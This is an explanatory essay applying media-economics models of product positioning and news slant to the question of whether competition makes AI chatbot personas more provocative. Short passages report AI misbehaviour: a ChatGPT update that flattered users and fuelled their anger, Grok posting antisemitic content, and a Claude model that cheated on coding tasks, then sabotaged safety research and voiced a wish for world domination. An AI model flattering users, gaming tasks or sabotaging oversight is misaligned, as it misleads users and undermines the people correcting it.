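# Does competition make chatbot personas more provocative? Evidence from media economics

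## What is a chatbot persona, and how do companies compete on it?

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Its persona is the stable manner, opinions and limits that a company gives it through training and instructions. Two chatbots can draw on much the same facts but have very different personas, for example in whether they joke or agree to write erotica. The best-known products in the United States are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Copilot (Microsoft), Meta AI, Grok (xAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Character.ai, where people talk to invented characters.

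Companies choose these personas while watching one another. A product is provocative to the degree that its maker designs it to shock, offend, arouse or take sides, and competition could plausibly make products more provocative or less. Newspapers and broadcasters have long faced the same choice, and economists have studied whether rivals become similar and inoffensive or each seek a separate audience with more provocative material.

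### How a company makes a persona

A chatbot's persona draws on pretraining, in which a language model (the software underneath a chatbot) learns to predict how pieces of text continue. Text is full of people talking, so a model that predicts it well can produce the speech of many kinds of character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes later training as refining one such character, the "Assistant". Anthropic offers this as a theory and is unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour it explains.

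Companies refine a chatbot's persona partly through human ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then has it answer further prompts, scores those answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight on each signal shapes the model's manner. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with several other changes. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Users in a small trial before release had liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It blames the combination of changes more than the buttons alone for the unintended shift in persona.

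Companies also write down the character they want their chatbots to have. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Model Spec, the company's public guidelines for its models, ranks instructions by authority. Users cannot switch off the hard safety rules. The models should be truthful and objective unless someone explicitly asks for something else, but their tone and style can change with the context alone. A user who asks for a "roast" should generally get one, because the request outranks the default against abuse.

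To turn such a document into behaviour, a company can let the model do the rating. *An Introduction to Character Training*, in the RLHF Book, describes a method in which the model writes questions relevant to a listed trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of character training in *Open Character Training*. For each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving, sycophantic and malicious ones, they wrote about ten first-person statements. Another model wrote answers in that character, and they trained three small models to give answers like those instead of their ordinary ones. They then trained the models on text in which the models described themselves or conversed with a copy of themselves. The models' scores on common tests of ability hardly changed. If that holds for large commercial models,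 a company can change its chatbot's persona without giving up much capability.

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before each conversation, comes last. Anthropic's *System Prompts* says that Claude's prompt supplies the current date and encourages certain formatting habits. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. When OpenAI's model became too flattering in April 2025, the company first responded with a new system prompt on a Sunday night. Restoring the old model took about another day. A single line in the prompt can strongly affect the persona. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

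Companies can use more than one layer to reinforce the same trait. For political neutrality, Anthropic rewards balanced answers during training and also asks for them in the system prompt. These methods don't give exact control, and Anthropic has called its efforts to shape character "more of an art than a science".

Outsiders can see only some of the instructions that shape a chatbot's persona. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts and finds no such disclosure from OpenAI, Google or Meta. Willison (2026) says Anthropic is the only major laboratory that publishes them, and he had earlier found that the offending Grok line was missing from xAI's published prompts. For most products, outsiders therefore have to infer the persona from the chatbot's answers.

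### Four ways in which personas differ

A user might send every chatbot the same request: "I've drafted a speech asking the council to raise the city's minimum wage. Is it any good, and can you add a joke about the mayor?" The answers below are invented, and each is a strong example of one dimension.

| Dimension | What varies | An answer to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | How the chatbot says something, whatever opinion it expresses | "It reads like a parking notice. Cut the first page before somebody dies of it." |
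| Slant | A consistent lean towards one political side | "A good start! I've added three studies in which higher minimum wages reduced poverty." (It leaves out the studies that found job losses.) |
| Sycophancy | Flattery, or support for what the user already believes or wants | "This is the finest speech on wages I have read. Don't change a word." |
| Permissiveness | How much sexual, violent or offensive content the product will produce | An obscene joke about the mayor's marriage, where a stricter product would supply one about potholes |

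The dimensions can vary independently. A chatbot would be rude but politically neutral if it called the speech dull, complained that it ignores the evidence on jobs, and was just as scathing about an opponent's speech that ignores the evidence on poverty. The answer in the slant row is polite, and a reader who saw only that answer might never notice the lean. Slant is easier to see across many answers, especially when people on opposite sides ask for the same help.

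Maiya and colleagues give an example of tone varying widely while permissiveness stayed the same. They asked several versions of one model where to buy steroids, and every version declined. The sarcastic one teased the user about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches, and the poetic one mentioned rivers that carve stone.

In practice, these dimensions are harder to separate. Before the April 2025 release, some of OpenAI's expert testers worried about the model's changed tone and style, but the company's planned checks didn't include sycophancy. Training one trait can also change others. Anthropic found that after it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. The company's explanation is that cheating implies a certain sort of character, and the model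 takes on that character's other traits too. A firm that trains a chatbot to be rude may therefore also change its slant and permissiveness.

Provocativeness covers tone, slant and permissiveness. Sycophancy is different because a flattering chatbot rarely offends the user, though it can make an already angry user angrier.

### Why persona matters more when quality is close

Economists call product differentiation vertical when all buyers would prefer the same product at equal prices, and horizontal when buyers disagree about which is better. Accuracy is vertical because everyone would choose the more accurate chatbot, while tone and slant are clearly horizontal. OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, that "a single default can't capture every preference".

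If one chatbot answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and its rival answers 70, nearly everyone will use the better one, including people who find its manner grating. If the rival improves to 94, few users will notice the remaining gap, but they will see each chatbot's manner in every reply, so taste starts to decide which one they use. Price has little effect on that choice because most people pay nothing. In a survey of US adults for the research group Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) found that 4% paid for a ChatGPT subscription themselves and 3% for Gemini.

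Differences in manner are hard to tell from differences in vertical quality from outside, as a recent case shows. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, and its annualised revenue ended that month at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that attributes the stagnation partly to the model's poor reception. According to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called the model very smart on launch day and admitted that the company had much to do to make its models easier to use and work with. That sounds like a problem with manner, but an early tester found the model almost unusable on complex tasks, which is a problem with vertical quality. The revenue figures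 don't distinguish between the effects of the two.

### Who uses which chatbot

Two surveys from early 2026 measured chatbot use in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) gives the share of adults who say they "ever use" each of seven products, based on a survey of 5,119 people on February 17–23. Ipsos asked 2,021 adults on March 3–6 which services they had used in the past week.

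| Chatbot | Ever use, % of US adults (Pew Research Center) | Used in the past week, % of US adults (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44 | 31 |
| Gemini | 24 | 21 |
| Copilot | 17 | 11 |
| Meta AI | 14 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 5 |
| Claude | 6 | 3 |
| Character.ai | 3 | 1 |

"Ever use" measures reach, so it counts a person who opens ChatGPT every other month the same as one who has it open all day. "Used in the past week" is closer to a measure of current habit, but it misses some occasional users and gives little information about how much people use the product. A third of the people who had used an AI service that week had done so on a single day. Neither question measures which product people prefer.

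About half of adults use no chatbot, yet Pew's seven shares add up to 116%, so the average user has more than two products (economists call this multi-homing). Gemini seems unusually good at keeping users, with almost as many weekly users as occasional ones, but 47% of the Gemini users Ipsos asked had seen an AI summary above ordinary Google results, and only 39% had typed a question into Gemini itself. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share was 34% a year earlier, but Pew changed the wording of the question in between, which may explain part of the rise.

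How much a persona matters also depends on what people use chatbots for. Among people in the Ipsos survey who had used a chatbot in the past week, 80% had at some time used one to look up information or seek recommendations, where accuracy matters most. Fewer had used one for purposes where the persona is a large part of the appeal: 26% for personal reflection or for fun, and 10% for friendship or companionship.

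### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, advertising, products for businesses, and fees from developers who build on its models. Subscriptions are a large business even though few people pay. Huxiu reports that ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users at the start of December 2026.

Business customers matter at least as much. Huxiu puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $17 billion, or 1.7 times OpenAI's, although only 3% of American adults had used Claude in a given week. Forlini notes that Anthropic has made deep inroads with business customers. Much of its income depends little on the persona the public meets. For example, Anthropic's published system prompts don't apply to developers who reach Claude through its programming interface.

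Advertising is new and growing fast from a small base. ChatGPT began carrying ads in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By the end of August, their annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to twelve months) was $1 billion. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries (The Information says 83). The latest annualised figure, from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), is $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays. Even $3 billion is only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

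Advertising could still change what a company wants from a persona, because advertisers pay for users' attention, while subscribers pay for a service they find satisfying. OpenAI has tried to address this concern in advance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system that picks ads is separate from the one that writes replies, though it reads the conversation to find a match. In its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI also commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps this commitment.

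Companies can also gain users by bundling a chatbot with their other products. Meta puts its assistant inside its social apps, and 55% of the Meta AI users in the Ipsos survey had reached it through WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, compared with 21% through its own site or app. Microsoft does something similar with office software, and 61% of Copilot users had come across it inside another Microsoft product. Grok is built into the social network X, but Ipsos had too few Grok users to report how they reached it. People can end up using a bundled chatbot without having chosen its persona, so its market share is weak evidence about what people like.

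### What would count as an answer

Competitors converge when they choose similar positions, and they segment the market when they choose different positions that each serve a different part of the audience. To tell which is happening, a researcher could put the same few hundred requests to every major chatbot after each release and score the answers separately for tone, slant, sycophancy and permissiveness. If the gaps between products shrink over time on some dimension, the products are converging on it. Segmentation requires that the gaps persist or widen and also that users sort themselves, so that people who like bluntness choose the blunt product. A market could easily converge on slant while it segments on tone.

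Convergence between chatbot personas could be measured with a method used by Maiya and colleagues. They had three models choose repeatedly between pairs of traits from a list of about 150, then ranked the traits by how often each model chose them. Before character training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. After all three had the same character training, the average was 0.87. A similar rise across rival commercial chatbots would be good evidence that their personas are converging.

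How much chatbots differ from one another is separate from how provocative they are on average. For example, three chatbots might score 2, 5 and 8 out of ten for permissiveness. They converge if they all move to 5 or all move to 8, but only the move to 8 makes the market more provocative on average. A move to 1, 5 and 9 widens the gaps without changing the average. Selectable personality settings complicate the scoring because one product can have several scores, so a fair test would record both the default score and the range available.

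Even a clear pattern in personas wouldn't show that competition caused it. Companies might develop similar personas without competing, because they face the same laws or train on much the same text. Evidence that competition is the cause would have to show a company changing its persona soon after a rival enters or gains users, or personas differing between markets with many rivals and markets with few.

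## When do competitors move apart, and when do they copy each other?

Economists usually model choosing a product's character as choosing a point on a line, an idea from Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929). In his model, buyers are spread evenly along a main street, two merchants decide where on it to open their shops, and each buyer bears the cost of carrying the goods home. Hotelling meant the street to stand for any quality on which tastes differ. In his example, two cider merchants trade side by side, and one sells a sweeter cider. Customers differ in how sour they like their cider, and their displeasure at drinking the wrong one takes the place of the cost of carrying goods home.

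A chatbot's tone can be modelled the same way, as a point on a line from 0 (mildest) to 1 (most abrasive). Every user has a favourite point on the line and likes a product less the further it is from that point. Where two companies place their products depends heavily on whether they compete on price.

### Fixed prices bring two sellers together

Suppose the companies can't compete on price, for instance because both products are free, and each wants as many users as possible. The line has 100 evenly spaced users. Company A starts at 0.2 and company B at 0.8, so each serves the 50 users nearest to it. If A moves to 0.6, the halfway point between the products shifts from 0.5 to 0.7, and A gets 70 users. B can respond by moving to 0.59, just on the other side of A, which gives it almost 60. They stop only when both are at 0.5, where each has 50 users and would lose some by moving in either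 direction.

*The media and advertising* (Anderson and Gabszewicz, 2005), a survey of media economics, applies this reasoning to two broadcasters who care only about audience size. Both choose exactly the same type of programme. Hotelling saw the pattern in politics too. He wrote that the Democratic Party could move towards the Republican position on tariffs without fear of losing fanatical free-traders, who would still prefer it to the Republicans. He also complained of "an excessive sameness" in everything from furniture to churches.

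This sameness is bad for buyers. If the two products were at 0.25 and 0.75, every buyer would be within a quarter of the line of one. With both at the centre, buyers at the ends are half the line away.

With fixed prices, companies don't stay crowded at the centre once there are more than two of them, although Hotelling expected later arrivals to gather there too. If three are at the centre, each has about 33 users, and one that moves slightly to the left gets nearly 50. Another then moves slightly to the right, which leaves the third with almost no users, so it moves outside the other two, and the three never settle. Four companies can settle in pairs at 0.25 and 0.75, with 25 users each and nothing to gain from moving. On a scale of tone, that would mean two fairly mild chatbots and two fairly abrasive ones, each with a near copy.

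### Price competition drives sellers apart

The merchants in Hotelling's model set prices, and he thought they would still crowd together. Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse found an error in his proof (*On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, 1979). When two shops are close together, either merchant can take the whole market by undercutting the other's price by slightly more than the cost of travel between them.

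For example, suppose there is one unit of customers on a line of length 1, walking the full length costs 4, and production costs nothing. Under Hotelling's formula, both merchants charge 4 and earn 2 each. If the shops are at 0.4 and 0.6, the walk between them costs 0.8, so a merchant who cuts its price to just under 3.2 wins every customer and earns almost 3.2. The other merchant has to respond, and no pair of prices is stable. For shops placed symmetrically, stable prices exist only if each shop is within a quarter of the line's length from its own end. Hotelling's argument fails near the centre, where he thought the merchants would end up.

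d'Aspremont and his colleagues then changed one assumption. They let the cost of distance grow with its square, so that a customer whose product is twice as far from the ideal suffers four times the displeasure. Stable prices now exist for every pair of positions. The sellers choose their positions first and their prices afterwards, knowing how each position will affect the prices. When they stand at equal distances from the centre, each charges the cost parameter times the gap between them. The table works this out for a cost parameter of 4 and one unit of customers, half of whom buy from each seller.

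| Positions of the two sellers | Price | Profit of each seller | Average displeasure per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the centre | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| One quarter and three quarters | 2 | 1 | 0.08 |
| The two ends | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| A quarter of a length beyond each end | 6 | 3 | 1.08 |

When both sellers are at the centre, their products are identical, so customers look only at price and the sellers undercut each other until neither makes a profit. When the sellers are at opposite ends, most customers clearly prefer one product and won't switch for a small discount, so both sellers can charge more.

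In the table, both sellers move at once, but a seller who moves toward the middle alone also loses profit. Suppose both start at opposite ends and A moves to 0.25. A's share of customers rises from 50% to 54%. But the products are now more alike, so B cuts its price from 4 to 2.75 and A can charge only 3.25. A's profit falls from 2 to 1.76 because the lower price outweighs the gain in customers.

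The last row of the table comes from a remark by Anderson and Gabszewicz. If the sellers are free to leave the line, they stop a quarter of its length past each end, with products more extreme than any customer's taste. Two companies could similarly sell personas that are too extreme for all of their users, because the distance between the personas keeps prices high. The result assumes that every customer buys something, however badly it suits them. A person in the middle of the line would pay 6 for a product that causes 2.25 of displeasure, and in a real market many such people would buy nothing.

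Whether sellers move to the ends also depends on how displeasure grows with distance. d'Aspremont and his colleagues offered squared costs as a counterexample to Hotelling, but they had found another cost function that also rises ever faster with distance and for which no stable prices exist. Their paper is good evidence that price competition gives sellers a reason to keep apart, but much weaker evidence that they will move all the way to the ends.

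Whether moving apart makes chatbots more provocative depends on the dimension of persona. Both ends of the political spectrum are partisan, so two chatbots that separate on political slant both become more provocative. (In some models, outlets also slant because readers want to see their beliefs confirmed.) Permissiveness has a prudish end, so if two chatbots separate on it, one becomes stricter and the other looser, and the average may not change.

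### When a niche gets its own product

A line can represent tastes that vary gradually, but some audiences fall into separate groups. The economist Peter Steiner modelled radio audiences as separate groups in 1952. *Program Competition and Diversity in the New Video Industry* (Wildman and Owen, 1984) sets out the model's assumptions: stations earn their income from advertising, so it depends on how many people listen; stations that offer the same type of programme split its audience equally; and people don't listen if their favourite type isn't on the air.

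Suppose 70 listeners want plain programming and 20 want provocative programming. The owner of the only station chooses plain programming and gets all 70. The owner of a second station also chooses plain programming, because half of the 70 is 35, which is more than 20. A third owner does the same, since three plain stations would each have about 23 listeners. A fourth plain station would have only 17.5, so the fourth owner serves the 20 who want provocation. Those 20 get nothing they want until the fourth station opens, because the first three all offer the same kind of programming.

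If one owner had both stations, a second plain station would only take listeners from the first, so the owner would instead make it provocative and reach all 90 listeners. Steiner concluded that a monopoly might serve listeners better than competition does.

That conclusion fails if people will listen to something they like less. *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (Beebe, 1977) gives counterexamples of this kind. If the 20 would accept plain programming when nothing else is on, the single owner needs only one plain station to reach all 90 listeners and drops the provocative one. It also takes more competitors before one serves the 20. Four plain stations would now have 22.5 listeners each, so the fourth owner also chooses plain programming. A fifth plain station would have only 18, so its owner serves the 20 instead.

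Economists call a programme that everybody will tolerate the lowest common denominator, and it can be a provocative one. If 30 people want politics, 30 want sport and 30 want drama, and all of them will watch a shock show when their favourite is missing, a monopolist shows only the shock show and gets all 90 viewers. With four competing channels, nobody shows it. If all four did, each would get 22.5 viewers, and a channel that switched to sport would get 30. Once politics, sport and drama are all available, the shock show has no audience. Competition can therefore remove provocative material that people accept but don't prefer.

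A niche must also be large enough to cover the cost of serving it. If a station needs 22 listeners to break even, three plain stations survive, but no competing owner will serve the group of 20, however many frequencies are free. Wildman and Owen note that adding channels eventually brings programmes for every group large enough to cover their cost, but not for smaller ones. American radio fits this pattern. In *Preference Externalities*, Waldfogel (1999) found that the number of stations aimed at black listeners rose with a city's black population but not with its white population, so small groups had less variety. His data concern groups with different tastes in radio, not a taste for provocation, but audience size should matter in the same way.

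Wildman and Owen also explain why a niche is more likely to be served when listeners pay than when advertisers do. Advertisers who pay for exposure value a devoted listener the same as an indifferent one, but a station that charges its listeners can earn more from the devoted ones. If the 20 would pay 4 each for provocation and the 70 would pay only 1 each for plain programmes, the niche is worth 80 and the majority 70, so the station would serve the niche first. Wildman and Owen summarise a model by Michael Spence and Bruce Owen as showing that markets funded by advertising are biased against programmes with small but devoted audiences, and that direct payment greatly reduces the bias.

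### How advertising pulls newspapers to the centre

Most newspapers have earned money from both cover prices and advertising. *Press advertising and the ascent of the `Pensée Unique'* (Gabszewicz, Laussel and Sonnac, 2001) includes both in one model. (The French phrase means a single accepted way of thinking.) Two publishers choose a political position, then a cover price, then a rate for advertisers. As in the 1979 model, readers dislike a paper in proportion to the square of its political distance from them. They don't mind advertisements. Each additional reader brings a publisher both the cover price and more advertising revenue.

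*Collusion and the political differentiation of newspapers* (Antonielli and Filistrucchi, 2011) restates the model with exact thresholds. The example here uses the same numbers as before, with a cost parameter of 4, one unit of readers and no printing costs. If advertisers pay 1 per reader, publishers at the ends cut their cover price from 4 to 3 and still earn 2 each. Competition has passed all the advertising income on to readers, and the publishers have no new reason to move.

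Neither publisher can safely stay at its end once advertisers pay more than 2 per reader. Its rival could then move right beside it, give the paper away and attract nearly all the readers. The rival's advertising income would be more than the 2 it earned at its own end.

At the centre, both papers are free and each publisher earns half the advertising income. A publisher who moved to an end could charge a cover price again and would earn about 0.69. So the centre is stable once advertising income reaches about 1.39 per reader, twice that amount. Between 1.39 and 2, publishers may settle either at the ends or at the centre, and above 2 only the centre is stable. If advertisers pay 3 per reader, each publisher earns 1.5 at the centre. Each would earn 2 if both stayed at the ends, but neither can trust the other to stay there.

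The thresholds are generally higher when readers have stronger political preferences. Advertising revenue that would lead newspapers to take similar positions when those preferences are mild may not be enough when they are strong.

The pull to the centre depends on a limit to how low prices can go. Anderson and Gabszewicz point out that if publishers could pay people to read, they would compete by spending their advertising revenue on those payments, and would stay at the ends. The pull also depends on readers not minding advertisements. In a model of free television by Martin Peitz and Tommaso Valletti, which Anderson and Gabszewicz describe, channels move further apart the more viewers dislike commercials. Broadcasters compete for viewers by showing fewer commercials, and offering different programmes softens that competition just as it softens competition on price. According to Behringer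 and Filistrucchi's *Hotelling competition and political differentiation with more than two newspapers*, having more newspapers weakens the pull to the centre but doesn't end it.

### Which conditions hold for chatbots

Chatbot companies are funded by both subscriptions and advertising. Among paying subscribers, a distinctive persona should reduce price competition, as distance does in the 1979 model, because a user who enjoys one chatbot's manner won't leave it over a small discount. Most people pay nothing, so companies can't compete for them by cutting prices, and should move towards the centre if each free user is worth enough. Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue, which suggests that it gives the company little reason to make that move. But free users may also subscribe later, and that possibility should influence a company in much the same way as advertising income.

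Even so, a boom in advertising wouldn't necessarily make free chatbots alike. Companies can in effect set a price below zero by giving free users a better model or a larger allowance, much like paying people to read a newspaper. They can also compete by showing fewer advertisements. Both would weaken the incentive to move towards the centre. Advertisers might strengthen it again by refusing to appear beside offensive material, but none of these economic models includes that possibility.

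Four stations were enough to serve the niche in Steiner's example, and Americans have at least seven well-known chatbots to choose from. But his equal split of the audience describes this market poorly, because ChatGPT has many more users than any rival. If the established plain station kept 55 of the 70 listeners whoever else arrived, the first newcomer would gain 15 listeners by copying it and 20 by being provocative, so it would choose to be provocative. A small company therefore has more reason than the market leader to offer a provocative persona, unless it can bundle its chatbot with other products, as Microsoft and Meta do.

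The niche can be a small share of the population and still be worth serving. One per cent of American adults is more than two million people. Waldfogel suggested that satellite and internet services might help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours', because these services gather scattered audiences into one market. Training a leading model is very expensive, but giving an existing model a new persona seems fairly cheap, judging by experiments by Maiya and colleagues. A company that already has a good model may therefore need few extra users to justify a provocative version.

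A large chatbot company is in a similar position to Steiner's owner of two stations. It can offer a plain persona and a provocative one without taking users from itself, and researchers have begun to build formal models of AI markets in which one product can vary in this way. Beebe's objection applies here too. If people who would enjoy provocation already use the plain persona, the company gains little by adding a provocative one until a rival threatens to take those users. On this reasoning, an established company would add a provocative option soon after a smaller rival had succeeded with one. Researchers could look for this pattern in the dates of product launches.

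When separate companies collude, their positions depend on what they agree on. Antonielli and Filistrucchi find that two publishers who agree on both prices and positions settle between the centre and the ends. These positions suit readers' tastes better than the centre or the ends would, but readers pay more. Publishers who agree only on prices both choose the centre, no matter how little advertisers pay, because they then compete only for readers. Chatbot companies that charged the same price out of habit would face similar pressure to copy one another.

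It is harder to judge how willing people are to accept a second choice. Hotelling conceded that sellers crowd together less when badly served customers buy less, and many Americans don't use chatbots. Some of them might use one if they liked its persona, but others may have no use for any chatbot, and surveys of which chatbots people use can't distinguish the two groups.

People who use chatbots often use several, but nearly all the models above assume that each person uses only one product. Suppose that 30 of the 70 people who prefer a plain product also enjoy a provocative one now and then. A provocative product could then reach 50 people, although only 20 prefer it. The 30 extra users would bring in less revenue than 30 people who used only that product. Ambrus, Calvano and Reisinger show that an outlet earns less from people whom advertisers can also reach through a rival, because competition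 lowers the price of reaching them. A chatbot that people mostly use on the side would therefore earn little from advertising, and many of those people may be unwilling to pay for a second subscription.

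## Does competition make news outlets more slanted?

People read newspapers for facts as well as to have their views confirmed, but models that place products on a line leave out the demand for facts. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) includes both motives and examines whether a second newspaper makes reporting more accurate. In their model, a second newspaper lowers prices but doesn't remove slant, and when readers disagree with one another, both papers are more slanted than a single paper would be.

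"The Market for News" illustrates slant with two newspapers that report a rise in US unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3% differently, without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate without the old one, and quotes an economist who blames the government. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", mentions the small rise without saying how high unemployment is, and quotes an optimistic stock-market strategist.

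### What a reader dislikes

In the model, a reader's satisfaction with a paper is

*u* − *c* × (slant)² − *k* × (news − belief)² − price

where *u* is the basic value of reading a paper and slant is the gap between the news as printed and the data behind it. The weight *c* measures how much readers dislike slant, which costs them effort to see through. The weight *k* measures how much they dislike news that contradicts what they believe.

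Suppose the data show economic growth of 2%, the reader believes it is 6%, and both weights are 1. If the paper prints 2%, the reader suffers 16 from contradiction. If it prints 6%, the reader suffers 16 from slant. If it prints 4%, the reader suffers 4 from each, and the total of 8 is the lowest possible. In general, the best figure for the reader lies a fraction *k* ÷ (*c* + *k*) of the way from the data to the reader's belief. If contradiction bothers the reader three times as much as slant, that fraction is three quarters and the best figure is 5%.

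When all readers hold the same belief, a single publisher prints this mixture and charges as much as readers will pay for it. A second publisher can't win them over with a more accurate paper, because they would like it less. Both print the same slanted news, and competition only lowers the price. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this on subjects such as foreign countries and crime, where most of a paper's readers think alike. If readers don't mind contradiction at all, even a single publisher won't slant the news, so competition doesn't make it more accurate.

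### Two papers for a divided readership

Now let beliefs run evenly from −*B* on the left to *B* on the right. A single publisher writes for the middle. Two publishers who compete on price write for readers at

−3/2 × *B* and 3/2 × *B*

although no such readers exist. As with the sellers who moved past the ends of the line, papers that differ more can charge more.

Suppose *B* = 1 and both weights equal 1. If the publishers wrote for their most extreme readers, at −1 and 1, each would charge 2 and sell to half the public. If the left-wing publisher alone then shifted its target to −1.5, it would lose some readers near the middle, and its share would fall from 50% to 46%. But because the two papers would be less alike, it could charge 2.29, and its profit would rise by 5%. The right-wing publisher has the same incentive. Once their targets reach −1.5 and 1.5, each charges 3, and neither gains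 by moving further out, because the loss of readers would outweigh the higher price.

The 3/2 describes the imaginary reader for whom a publisher writes, and the printed news falls between that reader's belief and the data. In the example, if the data are neutral (0), the right-wing paper prints 0.75. Its most extreme reader believes 1 and would prefer 0.5. The paper is therefore more slanted than any of its readers wants, but less extreme than some of their beliefs. With neutral data, the news is more extreme than the most extreme reader's belief only if readers mind contradiction more than twice as much as slant.

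Here too, the result holds only if people in the middle keep buying. If beliefs are too far apart for that, the publishers move closer together and may even end up inside the range of beliefs. The overshoot comes from competition rather than from variety itself, because a company that owned both papers would have no rival's price cuts to fear. It would still separate the papers to suit its readers' tastes, but not beyond the most extreme of those tastes.

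This leads Mullainathan and Shleifer to the testable prediction that a moderate outlet with a market to itself may move right if a left-wing outlet enters.

### What a person who reads both papers learns

Slanted papers can still inform a careful reader. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that publishers slant by leaving facts out, never by inventing them. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about a president's conduct, five of them favourable. The paper that supports the president drops two unfavourable facts, and the hostile paper drops two favourable ones. Anyone who reads both learns all ten. If both papers supported the president, a reader of both would learn only what the less slanted one printed. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that disagreement among readers improves accuracy more than competition does, at least for people who follow all the news.

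The reader has to pool the facts from both papers, because averaging their overall impressions doesn't work. In the numerical example, if the data are at 1, the right-wing paper prints 1.25 and the left-wing paper prints −0.25, so the average is 0.5 rather than 1. Pooling can also fail when the news is very surprising. If the data are at 2, beyond both publishers' targets, both papers play the story down and omit some of the same facts.

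In the model, too few people read both papers to affect what either one prints. If most people did, the publishers' incentives would be different, and the 3/2 formula would no longer follow.

### Slanting to look accurate

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2006) offers another explanation, which assumes that readers want only the truth. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) restates it in a simple form. A question has two possible answers, and readers are fairly sure which one is right. Some outlets always know the truth and report it, while ordinary outlets rely on sources that are sometimes wrong. Readers can't tell which kind they are reading.

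When a report contradicts a firm belief, readers reasonably suspect a mistake. An ordinary outlet that always printed what its sources told it would therefore lose credibility whenever it surprised readers, so it sometimes prints what they expect instead. It doesn't always do this, because readers know about the temptation and give an outlet less credit for confirming their beliefs.

If *p* is how sure readers are and *q* is how often the sources are right, the outlet reverses this share of the findings that contradict its readers:

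(2*p* − 1)(1 − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

| How sure readers are of the answer | Findings reversed if sources are right 80% of the time | Findings reversed if sources are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 9% | 5% |
| 80% | 38% | 23% |
| 90% | 62% | 44% |

Better sources reduce the distortion, and firmer beliefs increase it. The distortion harms readers and sometimes the outlet. When few outlets are all-knowing, an ordinary one would earn more if someone could force it to be honest.

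The distortion shrinks if readers might learn the truth before they judge the outlet, and it disappears if they are certain to. An outlet gains nothing by forecasting the weather its audience hopes for, but it can safely confirm what people already think about whether a government stimulus raised national income, because the answer may never be clear. Competition reduces slant in this model because a competitor's reports give readers something to check the first outlet against, which makes slanting the news riskier. Gentzkow and his co-authors add that outlets' usual incentive to take different positions can still work against this effect.

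The two models differ on why readers dislike being contradicted. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers find it unpleasant even when the report is true, while in Gentzkow and Shapiro's, they take it as a sign of error. If the truth came out a week later and showed that their paper was wrong, Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers would stay with it, but Gentzkow and Shapiro's might switch. Economists call both kinds of slant demand-driven because they come from what the audience believes and can arise even if the publisher has no political views.

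A rational reader can also want slant for a practical reason. Gentzkow and colleagues describe readers who let an outlet decide for them, for instance by following its endorsements. A voter who would abandon the right-wing party only on overwhelming evidence is best served by a paper that requires equally strong evidence before endorsing the left. Such a reader wants a paper that shares their priorities but has no use for false reports.

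### When the owner wants the slant

Slant is owner-driven when an owner gives up some profit to serve their politics. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, owners care about both advertising income and how many people act as the owner would like. A sole owner with strong views slants the news, but never completely, because people would then stop listening and the owner would persuade nobody.

In this version, readers want accurate news, and adding a second outlet removes the slant altogether. Whichever outlet slants slightly less takes the whole audience, so both keep reducing their slant until neither has any. This happens even when both owners have the same politics. Isabelle Brocas and her co-authors found that two outlets aren't enough if an outlet can also obscure its rival's reports. Restoring accuracy then takes two outlets on each side of the argument.

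So a policy that increases competition can reduce slant where owners use their outlets to promote a cause, but increase it where readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed.

### What newspapers did

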